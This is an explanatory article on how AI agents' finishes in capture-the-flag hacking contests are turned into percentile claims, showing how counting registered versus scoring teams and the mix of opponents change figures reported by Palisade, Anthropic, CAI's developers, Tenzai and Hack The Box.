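# What a top-ten-percent finish by an AI team in an open hacking contest shows

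## How a capture-the-flag contest ranks its teams

A capture-the-flag (CTF) contest is a timed hacking competition. Teams solve security tasks and prove each solution by submitting a hidden string of text called the flag. Hackers have competed this way since at least 1996. AI developers and evaluators now also enter AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses its own next step, carries it out and reads the result.

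In March 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies what attackers can do with AI systems, ran AI tracks at two open contests. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported a "top-5%" finish in one, which had about 400 teams, and a "top-10%" finish in the other, which had about 8,000. They go further in their conclusion, writing that the best AI in the larger contest outperformed 90% of humans. What these percentages show about how well the AI systems can hack depends on how a contest turns solved tasks into a rank, and on who else is ranked.

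AI entries have done better since. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent that won a live four-hour contest against 21 human teams that had solved at least one task. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that 17 of the top 25 teams at a large 2026 contest for companies had AI agents among their members. The 2025 figures are still worth examining because the newer results are also given as places on a scoreboard.

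### From sign-up to scoreboard

The "top 10%" contest was Cyber Apocalypse, an easy-to-enter event that the training company Hack The Box holds every year. According to Hack The Box's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025*, a player opened an account, created a team of one to 20 people and joined for free from anywhere. Registration opened almost seven weeks before the start. The entry rules required no qualifications, and the advertised difficulty ran from beginner to advanced.

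In the Jeopardy format, every team sees the same board of separate tasks, called challenges, when the contest starts and works on them independently of the other teams. CTFd's *What is Capture The Flag?*, a guide from a maker of contest software, calls this format the most common. In the rarer attack-and-defence format, each team runs its own copy of some vulnerable software, patches it, and breaks into the copies its rivals run.

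A Jeopardy challenge consists of a short description and some material to work on: a program, a piece of source code, a recording of network traffic, or the address of a deliberately vulnerable server. Most boards sort their challenges into categories, and five of these are standard:

- **Cryptography:** recover a secret from a cipher that someone designed or used badly.
- **Reverse engineering:** work out what a compiled program does without its source code.
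- **Web:** find and use a flaw in a website.
- **Binary exploitation**, or "pwn": feed a running program input that makes it do something its author never intended.
- **Forensics:** dig evidence out of a disk image, a memory dump or a traffic recording.

Cyber Apocalypse had all five categories, plus hardware and coding. The "top 5%" contest, called AI vs. Humans, had only cryptography and reverse engineering, at levels from "Very Easy" to "Medium" according to the contest directory CTFtime.

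Each flag earns points, and harder challenges usually earn more. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a university contest with 17 challenges, each worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on whether the organisers had graded it easy, medium or hard. Some organisers instead use dynamic scoring, which lowers a challenge's value as more teams solve it. A team collects the points for a flag once, however many of its members find it. A team that has done nine-tenths of the work on a single-flag challenge gets no points for it.

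When the contest ends, the organisers sort the teams by points. Ties are common, and organisers usually break them by time. In AI vs. Humans, the faster of two teams with the same number of solves ranked higher. The 2025 spring rules of picoCTF, a contest for schools and colleges, used time only if several teams had solved everything. Contests also differ in length. The one that the *STRIATUM-CTF* agent won lasted four hours, AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours, and Cyber Apocalypse lasted five days. picoCTF runs for ten days.

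### One challenge from start to finish

"Cookie Monster Secret Recipe" was an easy web challenge at picoCTF 2025, worth 50 points. The task text was a link and a story that Cookie Monster had hidden his recipe somewhere on his website. A player's write-up, *Cookie Monster Secret Recipe* (mH4ck3r0n3, 2025), records the steps to solve it.

The link led to a login page. The player typed "admin" as both username and password, and the site answered that it needed no credentials, only cookies. A cookie, in the web sense, is a small piece of text that a site stores in the visitor's browser. The player looked up what this site had stored and found a long run of letters and digits that looked like Base64, a standard way of writing data in ordinary characters. Base64 is not encryption, and anyone can reverse it. One command turned the cookie into this:

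`picoCTF{c00k1e_m0nster_l0ves_c00kies_771D5EB0}`

That string is the flag. The player submitted it, collected 50 points and rated the difficulty 0 out of 10. About 3,500 solves had already been recorded.

An expert challenge also ends with submitting a string, but finding it can take a strong team many hours. In both cases the scoring system checks only whether the string is correct. It doesn't record whether the team reasoned its way to the flag, recognised a trick from an earlier contest or had a language model solve the challenge.

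### Who holds contests, and for whom

Hundreds of contests take place each year. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF for players aged 13 and over, with separate scoreboards for US school pupils and for students in Japan and Africa, and a global one that anybody can join. The US cybersecurity agency CISA holds one for federal civilian staff and the military, and Hack The Box holds one for company teams. The top contest is at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and CTFtime likens it to a World Cup. Its qualifying round is an online Jeopardy contest with open registration, and the finals are attack-and-defence.

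Tang and colleagues order these events by difficulty. School contests such as picoCTF are the easiest and rely on well-known weaknesses that take only a few steps to exploit. University contests come next, and DEF CON is at the expert level. The levels differ so much in difficulty that knowing which contest a team entered is often more informative than knowing its rank.

### AI teams, and why evaluators enter them

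An AI team is a contest entry in which AI agents do most of the solving, with whatever human help the rules or the team allow. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions in the first half of 2025, with varying amounts of help. In AI vs. Humans, a researcher started a script and went back to moving into a new flat while Claude read the challenge files and submitted flags. For part of picoCTF, a researcher copied challenges into a chat window by hand and discussed them with the model, which was the slowest stretch of that entry.

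The main difference between those two arrangements was the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act. A language model alone only produces text, so to solve the Cookie Monster challenge it needs software that sends requests to the website, returns the replies and runs the decoding command. A contest rank therefore reflects the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out about tests of agents in general.

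Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several attempts, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A tester who skips them may report that a model cannot do something that a more patient attacker will get it to do.

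Petrov and Volkov give the example of InterCode-CTF, a set of practice tasks taken from picoCTF. In the first published tests, AI solved at most 40% of the tasks. Five weeks of work on the harness and prompts raised that to 92%. On a Meta benchmark, the success rate on one class of memory flaw rose from 5% to 100% after Google's Project Zero team made what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent.

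One reason to enter a contest is to check whether in-house testing got the most out of a model. Outsiders bring harnesses that the evaluator did not think of, and prize money gives them a reason to try. Palisade set the difficulty of AI vs. Humans so that one of its own agents would solve about half of the 20 challenges, judging by its record on older tasks. That agent solved 14, while three outside teams each solved 19. Palisade's second entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt for hacking tasks, also solved 19, so in-house staff could have found the higher figure themselves if they had tried that agent first. The contest helped by getting several harnesses tried at once on the same tasks.

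Organisers also write new challenges for each contest, so Anthropic could be sure that Claude had not seen the answers. A published benchmark leaks into training data over time, and a model may then repeat a solution it was trained on. Claude might still have known the methods that new challenges call for. When Palisade asked fast human teams in AI vs. Humans how they had kept up with the machines, the teams said they knew the standard techniques for such problems from years of play. A model can learn the same techniques from published write-ups.

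The third attraction is the comparison with humans. A 60% success rate on a benchmark means little to a minister or a company director. A place among several thousand human teams seems more meaningful, and Petrov and Volkov recommend contests partly because policymakers can interpret the results more easily than a benchmark score. However, a contest result is less reliable statistically, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Careful evaluators run each task several times, whereas a contest entry usually gets one run.

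### The percentile finish

Contest results usually reach the public as a percentile finish, which comes from one division:

**percentile finish = final rank ÷ number of teams counted × 100**

Dividing a team's rank by the number of teams that signed up shows how close to the top it finished, and a lower percentage is better. In AI vs. Humans, the best AI team came 20th out of 403, or 5.0%. In Cyber Apocalypse, the best AI team came 859th out of 8,129, or 10.6%, which is just outside the top tenth.

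The result measures a team's place relative to the others that entered, not its absolute skill, so it can change even if the AI system stays the same. If 400 more beginners had signed up for AI vs. Humans and all finished below the AI team, the same 19 solves would have put it in the top 2.5% (20 ÷ 803). If 60 more professional teams had entered instead and all finished above it, it would have been in the top 17% (80 ÷ 463).

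An absolute measure does not depend on which other teams compete. One example is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. A count of solves is only partly absolute, because it does not depend on the other teams but does depend on how hard the organisers made the challenges. Solve rates and percentiles can diverge, as the two Palisade contests show. The AI team CAI took both of the places above, less than two weeks apart. It solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest and 20 of 62 in the second, so its solve rate fell from 95% to 32%, while its percentile only slipped from 5 to 10.6.

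Claude's results that spring varied much more. It came 297th of 10,460 teams in picoCTF, inside the top 3%. In April, less than three weeks after picoCTF closed, Anthropic entered it in PlaidCTF, a contest for experts, where it solved no challenges. It also solved none in the DEF CON qualifier a week later. Claude is unlikely to have become worse at hacking in those few weeks. The challenges were harder and the opposing teams were stronger, although about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF scored zero.

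A percentile also doesn't show the gaps between teams' scores. In the contest that the *STRIATUM-CTF* agent won, the top three teams had 215, 205 and 200 points, and every other team had fewer than 135. Third place was five points behind second and more than 65 ahead of fourth, yet each gap counts as one rank. A percentile is even less informative when few teams compete. First place among that contest's 22 scoring teams is the top 4.5%, so a win there and 20th place in AI vs. Humans both round to "top 5%".

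The scoreboard ranks teams, not individual people. The 8,129 teams in Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 registered players, an average of just over two each, and a person playing alone counted as one team, just as a group of 20 did. Small teams could still place well. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) notes that a team of two came second in the smaller contest. But finishing ahead of 90% of teams is not the same as outperforming 90% of the human players.

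## Registered, active and scoring teams

The number of teams used to calculate a top-ten-percent finish depends on whether one counts registered, active or scoring teams. Registered teams signed up, active teams attempted at least one challenge, and scoring teams solved at least one. Signing up is usually free, so the three counts can differ widely. Bozdemir and Bertollo's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a ten-day contest in which players attacked AI models. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 attempted a challenge.

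### AI vs. Humans

Palisade and Hack The Box ran AI vs. Humans from 14 to 16 March 2025, with a prize pool of $7,500. To make it easier for AI developers to enter, they limited it to cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, which a team can solve entirely on its own computer.

Palisade invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, three research groups and two frontier labs. Petrov and Volkov had expected the startups to want the advertising value of a line such as "our agent outperforms X% of humans". None of the nine took part. One research group and one lab accepted, and the remaining outside entries came from people who had approached Palisade themselves. Among these was CAI, an agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. With two entries of Palisade's own, seven agents competed:

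| AI entry | Solved, of 20 | Rank | Share of 403 registered teams | Share of 158 scoring teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | top 5.2% | top 13.3% |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | top 7.4% | top 19.0% |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | top 8.2% | top 20.9% |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | top 8.4% | top 21.5% |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | top 16.1% | top 41.1% |
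| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | top 16.4% | top 41.8% |

Petrov and Volkov give both percentages for CAI, but their abstract includes only the "top-5%". The percentages differ because only one counts the 245 registered teams that solved nothing. Those teams make up almost two-thirds of the 383 that CAI finished ahead of.

Petrov and Volkov also write that most AI teams outperformed most humans. This claim holds under either count, because all seven agents finished in the upper half even among the teams that scored.

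### Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse began five days later, and Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest to enter. Only CAI's developers accepted, and Palisade entered three agents of its own.

| AI entry | Solved, of 62 | Rank | Share of 8,129 registered teams | Share of 3,994 scoring teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | top 30.7% | top 62.5% |
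| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | top 36.3% | top 73.9% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | top 39.4% | top 80.1% |

Here the choice of count changes the conclusion. More than half of the registered teams solved nothing, so a single solve was enough to put a team in the top half. All four agents are therefore in the top 40% of registered teams, including one that solved two challenges out of 62. Among scoring teams, three of the four are below the median, and React&Plan finished ahead of only a fifth of them. (Palisade hadn't built its harness for challenges on remote machines, which were about two-thirds of the board.)

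The claim that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans also depends on counting every registered team. CAI finished ahead of 89% of the teams that registered and 78% of those that solved at least one challenge.

### Converting one percentile into the other

The two percentiles are related by the contest's turnout:

**percentile among scoring teams = percentile among registered teams ÷ share of registered teams that scored**

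In AI vs. Humans, 39% of registered teams scored, so a finish in the top 5.0% of registered teams was in roughly the top 12.7% of scoring teams (5.0 ÷ 0.39). The table shows the same calculation for two more results from 2025. One is Claude's picoCTF entry, which solved 32 of 41 challenges. The other is from *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the challenges of the ASIS CTF qualifier, a contest that attracts some of the world's best teams.

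| Contest and AI entry | Rank | Registered teams | Scoring teams | Share that scored | Percentile, registered | Percentile, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, CAI | 20 | 403 | 158 | 39% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, CAI | 859 | 8,129 | 3,994 | 49% | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| picoCTF, Claude | 297 | 10,460 | 6,533 | 62% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| ASIS qualifier, GPT-5 | 25 | 715 | 368 | 51% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

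If a press release gives only "top 10%" and that figure is a share of registered teams, the same finish would fall somewhere between the top 16% and the top 26% of scoring teams at turnouts like these.

Evaluators sometimes count teams differently for different results. Anthropic describes Claude's picoCTF finish as the top 3%, which is a share of registered teams. In the same list, it gives Claude's place in AI vs. Humans as 30th of 161, which is close to the number of scoring teams. That is the top 19%, but it would have been the top 7.4% of registered teams. A reader who compares the two entries will think Claude's results differed more than they did.

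Palisade's May 2025 headline figure, "top 5%", was based on registered teams. In the November report, Reworr and colleagues based the headline on scoring teams, saying GPT-5 "outperformed 93% of humans", and put the registered figure of 97% in a footnote. The later finish was better by either count: the top 3.5% of registered teams, compared with 5.0% in May, and the top 6.8% of scoring teams, compared with 12.7%. The later opponents were also much stronger. Comparing the two headlines directly would wrongly suggest that AI had slipped by about two points.

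### Sources that disagree

The number of teams reported for AI vs. Humans varies by source. Petrov and Volkov count 158 scoring teams, 152 of them human. Anthropic counts 161 teams. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a paper by CAI's developers, gives 163 and ranks CAI 21st instead of 20th. Hack The Box reports about 150 active human teams in one part of an article and 403 human teams in another, although the 403 included the AI entries.

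Sources also differ on the number of AI entries. Petrov and Volkov's table lists seven agents, four with 19 solves, while Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five with 19. Anthropic says Claude came fourth among eight AI teams. Claude is almost certainly the entry listed as FCT, which came from a frontier lab and had the same overall rank and number of solves, but FCT is third among the AI teams in the table. The simplest explanation is that the table is missing one AI team that finished above 30th place.

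Rank 20 is the top 12.7% of 158 teams and the top 12.3% of 163, so the choice between these totals barely affects the percentile. The serious errors come from mixing the two kinds of count, as in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The article describes six AI teams facing roughly 150 human teams, then says that the best AI team finished in the top five percent. In a field of that size, the top five percent would end at about seventh place, but CAI came 20th.

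Solve counts have a similar problem. The 62 Cyber Apocalypse challenges had 77 flags in total, because some had more than one. Petrov and Volkov credit CAI with 20 of 62 challenges (32%), while the developers' first paper, *CAI* (2025), reports 30 of 77 flags (39%). Both figures are correct, but the developers also cite the flag count as evidence of progress, because CAI had captured 19 flags in AI vs. Humans a week earlier. Counted in challenges, CAI went from 19 to 20, and Cyber Apocalypse had three times as many challenges to choose from and a different range of difficulty.

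Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that CAI outperformed 99.7% of teams at its peak in Cyber Apocalypse. They get this figure by dividing its rank after three hours, 22nd, by all 8,129 registered teams. The contest lasted five days, and many of those teams had probably not started by the three-hour mark. The total also includes the half that never solved anything.

Human players also calculate their rank from registrations. In *Hack The Box*, a page about the event, the player Patel reports placing 1,294th out of 8,130 as "Top 16%", though this was the top 32% of scoring teams. AI developers who divide by sign-ups are doing the same thing, but their results are more likely than a player's portfolio to be read as evidence about national security.

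### Which teams should count

The objection to counting registered teams is that finishing ahead of a team that signed up but never competed shows nothing about an AI system's skill. The number of registered teams also rises when the organiser advertises more.

Counting only scoring teams has a less obvious flaw: it excludes teams because of their results. A team that worked all weekend and solved nothing still competed, and leaving it out makes the human field look better than it was. The same rule would also remove AI entries that scored nothing, such as Claude's in PlaidCTF.

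Active teams would be the best group to count, because that includes those who tried and failed and excludes those who never came. Organisers may well have the data. Petrov and Volkov explain that Hack The Box times players from the moment they first download a challenge's files or start its server, and a log of those moments would show which teams opened anything. But the published figures for the two Palisade contests don't include that count. (Reworr and colleagues do call their 368 teams "active", but they define the word as having solved at least one challenge.)

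Without a count of active teams, the two known percentiles set limits. The number of active teams lies between the number of scoring teams and the number of registered teams, so CAI finished between the top 5.0% and the top 12.7% of active teams in AI vs. Humans, and between the top 10.6% and the top 21.5% in Cyber Apocalypse. The true figures are probably closer to 12.7% and 21.5%, because both contests advertised challenges for beginners, and a team that made a real attempt would usually have solved at least one. In a contest for experts, where serious teams often score zero, the number of scoring teams would be a worse estimate of the number of active teams.

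Even some scoring teams hardly played. At Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box offered a 15% discount code to everyone who submitted at least one challenge. One solve also earned a place in a daily draw for a Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized hacking gadget. Some of the 3,994 scoring teams may have stopped after that one solve.

### A "top 1%" spread over six websites

A year after the nine startups did not take up Palisade's invitation, another startup made the kind of claim that Petrov and Volkov had expected. Tenzai, founded in 2025 to sell automated penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission, to find flaws), announced that its agent had reached the top 1% in six hacking competitions. Its chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, said the agent had outperformed "more than 125,000 human experts". This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from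 Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) attributed it to the company when reporting it on 18 March.

At least four of the six "competitions" are websites that are always open:

- **pwnable.tw** is a wargame site, meaning a permanent collection of challenges that anyone can try at any time. WeChall, a directory of such sites, lists it with 46 challenges and 32,879 accounts.
- **websec.fr** is also a wargame site, by its own description as quoted in *websec.fr writeup* (2023).
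- **Agent Breaker** is a free game with ten AI applications to break and a global leaderboard, according to Lakera's *Gandalf* page.
- **Dreamhack** is a teaching platform. Dreamhack offers lessons and wargames as well as separate CTFs, and Tenzai's announcement doesn't specify which of these its agent played.

The other two are websec.co.il and hack.arrrg.de. Tenzai gave no start date, end date, rank or number of solves for any of the six.

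On a site that never closes, the participant count can include every account ever opened, even those of people who tried one challenge years ago and never came back. Counting registered teams has the same weakness, but here the inactive accounts build up over years instead of weeks. If the counts from six sites are added together, a person with accounts on three of them may be counted three times. Opening a free account also doesn't show that someone is an expert.

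The top 1% is also a large group when the total is this big. It includes 328 accounts on pwnable.tw and 1,250 in a pool of 125,000. Gurvich acknowledged that a small group of exceptional hackers still outperforms the agent.

Another doubt is that solutions to old challenges may be in a model's training data. Tenzai anticipated this objection, saying that many of the sites restrict access to write-ups and that it was "nearly impossible" for answers to appear in public datasets. But the websec.fr write-up, which explains solutions to that site's levels, has been on the open web since 2023.

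The agent may still be very good. Most people who try the hardest challenges on such sites fail to solve them, and solving nearly all 46 on pwnable.tw would be impressive however many idle accounts the site has. Tenzai could show how good the agent is by publishing a list of the challenges it solved on each site.

Later versions of the claim made it sound more like a contest. OODA Loop's *This Startup's AI Beat 99% Of Humans In Six Elite Hacking Competitions* described 125,000 competitors who "faced off". By June, Tenzai (2026) was introducing itself as "ranked top 1% against 125,000 human hackers".

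## The mix of elite, student and casual teams

A percentile also depends on how good the counted teams are. The same AI system can finish in the top tenth of one contest and the bottom third of another because the contests attract different people.

### How the mix sets the percentile

Take an invented example. An AI team finishes ahead of every casual team, 70% of student teams and 5% of elite teams. The casual teams signed up out of curiosity and play for an hour or two, while the elite teams are good enough to reach the DEF CON finals. The share of the field that beats the AI is then:

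**share ahead of the AI = 0.30 × student share + 0.95 × elite share**

| Invented field | Casual | Student | Elite | Teams ahead of the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest, 2,000 teams | 1,200 (60%) | 700 (35%) | 100 (5%) | 305 | top 15% |
| Same contest, better advertised, 4,000 teams | 3,200 (80%) | 700 (17.5%) | 100 (2.5%) | 305 | top 8% |
| Invited field, 100 teams | 0 | 40 (40%) | 60 (60%) | 69 | 69% of teams beat it |

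The second contest has the same students and experts as the first, plus 2,000 additional casual teams. The same 305 teams (210 student and 95 elite) beat the AI in both contests, but the larger field halves its percentile, counted from the top. With the same skill, the AI finishes in the bottom third of the invited field.

A few elite teams make a large difference to the AI's rank. Adding ten elite teams would put nine or ten more teams ahead of it, while adding ten student teams would put three more ahead and adding ten casual teams would put none. In the first field, elite teams are only 5% of the total but almost a third of the teams ahead of the AI.

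The example keeps the three success rates fixed, but in a real contest they would vary with the difficulty of the challenges. The AI might keep up with most elite teams if the challenges were easy, and might solve nothing if they were very hard. Organisers who want expert players also tend to write harder challenges, so the mix of teams and the difficulty usually change together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a poor result.

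An exam percentile also depends on who else took the test. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score of 298 on the US bar exam was around the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez's 2024 re-analysis, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that figure to February sittings in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. Martínez put the same score below the 69th percentile among July candidates, at about the 62nd among first-time takers, and at about the 48th among those who passed.

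### Claude's results across seven fields

Anthropic's entries in the first half of 2025 closely resemble the invented example, because the company entered its models against very different opponents within five months. Two of the seven contests were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams defend a network while the organisers attack it.

| Contest in 2025 | Field | Claude's result | As a share of the field |
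|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | mostly school pupils, open to all | 297th of 10,460 | top 2.8% |
| AI vs. Humans | hobbyists, professionals and AI teams | 30th of 161 | top 18.6% |
| Airbnb's contest | invited teams from technology companies | 39th of about 180 | top 22% |
| CCDC western qualifier | college teams | 10th of 28 | top 36% |
| CCDC western regional | college teams that had qualified | 6th of 9 | top 67% |
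| PlaidCTF | experts | no solves | level with about 70% of teams |
| DEF CON qualifier | experts | no solves | |

picoCTF is aimed at middle and high school students, so the "top 3%" that Anthropic reports for it came against the weakest field of the seven.

The two CCDC rounds show what happens when a contest removes its weaker teams. Claude placed 10th in the qualifier and 6th in the regional round, but it fell from the top 36% to the top 67% because only qualified teams were left. The comparison is imperfect because conditions differed between the rounds. In the qualifier, the organisers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams, and Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given it an outdated tool. In the regional round, Claude had better tools and didn't have to defend the physical devices, such as security cameras, that the students had to defend. These differences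 probably helped Claude more than they hurt it in the regional round, but it still finished in the lower half.

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, and it would have solved nothing against a field of beginners, so the strength of the field can't explain those results. The field does affect how bad a zero looks. About 70% of PlaidCTF's entrants also solved nothing, so only about 30% finished ahead of Claude. At the CCDC regional, where Claude kept a network running for two days, five of the nine teams finished ahead of it. Judged by the share of teams ahead, Claude did better at PlaidCTF than at the CCDC regional, even though it achieved nothing at PlaidCTF.

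All seven results come from models of early 2025, and later models have done far better against strong teams. GPT-5 placed 25th out of 715 in the ASIS qualifier, a result reported in November 2025, against some of the teams that the early Claude entries could not compete with.

### One AI entry in two divisions

In July 2026, an AI entry came second in the junior division and 18th in the general division of Codegate, an international hacking contest held in Seoul. ZDNet Korea's *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (2026) reports that 3,333 people from 88 countries took part in the online preliminary round. Twenty teams reached the general final, and 20 individual players reached the junior final for under-19s. The Korean university KAIST and the Codegate security forum built the "AI hacker", which competed as an invited guest and could not win a prize.

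The general scoreboard had 21 entries including the AI, which worked without human intervention, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, so its 18th place put it ahead of three teams. If the junior ranking also consisted of the 20 finalists and the AI, second place there was in the top 9.5%, and it would be accurate to say either that the system finished in the top ten percent or that 81% of the general field beat it.

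The two divisions differed in more than player skill. According to the rules on CTFtime, junior challenges may differ from general ones, with some in common. Juniors competed alone for 12 hours, while general teams had up to four members and 24 hours.

Before the final, the organisers had already removed almost every team that the AI might have beaten. They admitted only the top 19 teams from the preliminary round and the previous year's champion, Blue Water. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, treated the AI's 18th place as a disappointment and a sign that AI could not yet surpass people. If 500 teams had entered the general preliminary and the AI would have beaten all those that failed to qualify, the same ability would have earned a "top 4%" finish (18 ÷ 500). The AI was a guest and skipped that round, so nobody knows whether it would have qualified. The human finalists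 may also have had help from AI, because 유 says the winning strategy was to combine several AI models.

The AI's rank also changed a lot during the contest. It was 18th with 750 points at 11:00 on the first morning, an hour after the start, and had climbed to seventh by about 14:00. A member of the organising company's staff told 김 that it had briefly been higher, but it finished 18th. The company's staff also warned that early ranks meant little, partly because many teams had solved challenges but were still checking their answers before submitting them. Blue Water, which had won in 2024 and 2025, was 17th after half an hour.

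### NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid is the largest contest so far with published results for AI and human teams at several skill levels. Hack The Box ran it for 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges across nine categories and four difficulty levels. The AI teams connected to the contest through Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give a model access to outside tools. People supervised the agents on these teams, so the figures compare people using agents with human-only teams.

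Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report addressed to heads of corporate security, gives all three counts of teams:

| | Human-only teams | AI-agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 441 | 87 |

Across all the teams that attempted something, the AI side's solve rate was 3.2 times the human one. The advantage shrank when the company compared only the better teams on each side:

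| Teams compared | AI solve rate as a multiple of the human rate | AI teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 | 120 | 958 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | about 30 | about 240 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | about 12 | about 96 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | about 6 | about 48 |

The team numbers in the lower three rows were calculated by taking the same percentage of each side. In its method note, Hack The Box says only that it filtered both sides by "overall ranking percentile". If it instead took the top 5% of a single combined scoreboard, that group had about 54 teams, and an unknown number of them were AI teams.

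Much of the AI teams' 3.2-to-1 advantage comes from teams that solved nothing, which made up 54% of active human teams but about 27% of active AI teams. Among teams with at least one solve, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Leaving out the scoreless teams shrinks the advantage about as much as keeping only the top 5% does.

Two things could explain why so few AI teams were scoreless. An agent may get a beginner to a first flag they would never have found alone. Or people who take the trouble to connect an agent may be more committed, and perhaps more skilled, than people who sign up out of curiosity. Teams chose which side to enter, so the results can't separate these explanations. The contest controlled only the challenges and the time limit, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison.

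Another reason the ratio of AI to human solve rates shrinks as the human teams get better is that no solve rate can exceed 100%. If 80% of the best human teams solve a challenge, the AI teams' rate can be at most 1.25 times as high, even if every AI team solves it.

Hack The Box treats all teams as representing early-career staff, the top 25% as mid-career staff and the top 5% as elite professionals. But a team's rank doesn't show what jobs its members have. An experienced professional who played for an hour would be in the lowest group, and a gifted student could be in the highest.

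### How the ratios work

Hack The Box calls its method mean-of-ratios. It divides the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human teams that did, then averages these ratios across the challenges.

In a hypothetical contest with two challenges, 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve the easy one, a ratio of 1.5. On the hard one, 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams succeed, a ratio of 5. The mean of the two ratios is 3.25, but the average AI team solves only about 1.6 times as many challenges as the average human team (32.5% of them versus 20.5%).

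The company chose this method to keep the challenges that most teams attempted from dominating the result. However, a challenge that hardly anyone solved then counts as much as one that hundreds did, and its ratio can be very large. The method gives a higher figure even for the very easy challenges. Among these, 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human teams succeeded, a ratio of 2.2, but the mean of the ratios is 2.40.

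The small number of AI teams in the top 5% makes the ratio of AI to human solve rates noisy. Suppose that 12 of 48 human teams solved a challenge, or 25%. If two of six AI teams solved it, the ratio is 1.33, and if three did, it is 2. Averaging over 36 challenges reduces some of this noise, but the same six teams are measured each time, so one unusually good team could raise the whole figure. The figure of 1.69 therefore describes about six teams and is a weak basis for predicting how the next six would do.

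The advantage also varied with difficulty, rising from 2.40 on very easy challenges to 3.89 on medium ones and then falling to 2.97 on hard ones. Hack The Box takes the fall as a sign of a limit on what AI can do. This has some support, because no AI team solved three of the challenges. Each of those three has a ratio of zero, which pulls the average down sharply. If the hard level had nine challenges, a quarter of the board, and included all three zeros, the other six would have averaged about 4.5. AI teams would then have had their largest advantage on the hard challenges they could solve.

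The advantage ranged by category from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. The report describes coding and reverse engineering as close to parity among elite teams, but it gives figures of 2.09 and 2.17, which are about double the human rate and higher than the 1.69 for elite teams overall. They may be figures for all teams, listed under the wrong heading.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This is the clearest evidence from NeuroGrid that the strongest people were still ahead in November 2025, and it doesn't depend on averages or on how many casual teams entered. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, though, because they had eight times as many teams and so more chances of an exceptional one.

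Measured by median solve time, AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved a challenge, 186% faster in the top 10% and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* instead describes AI teams as marginally slower on average across all solvers. Both may be right, because a few very slow solves can raise an average while barely affecting the median.

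### Team size and effort

Where a team finishes depends on how many people played and for how long, as well as on how good they are. Three players' accounts of picoCTF 2025 show how much this matters in the contest where Claude came 297th:

- Grissia (2025), in *picoCTF 2025 writeup*, describes a team of four that joined for only the last three of the ten days. It came 216th, 81 places above Claude.
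- bostick (2025) had never played in a contest before, worked on it from 7 to 11 March and then stopped. That was enough for 710th place, or the top 7%.
- shoutvoid (2025), in *picoCTF 2025*, was also new to contests and played alone. The result was 1,499th place with 1,835 of 8,510 points, which is the top 14% with less than a quarter of the points.

People who write about a contest afterwards are probably keener than the average entrant. Still, a beginner with a few free days could reach the top tenth of this field, so a top-ten-percent finish is no evidence of expert skill. Claude finished in the top 3%, but a small team that missed most of the contest placed higher.

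Team size limits differ between contests, and sometimes between rounds of the same contest. Codegate allowed any number of members in its preliminary round and four in its final, while Airbnb's contest allowed five.

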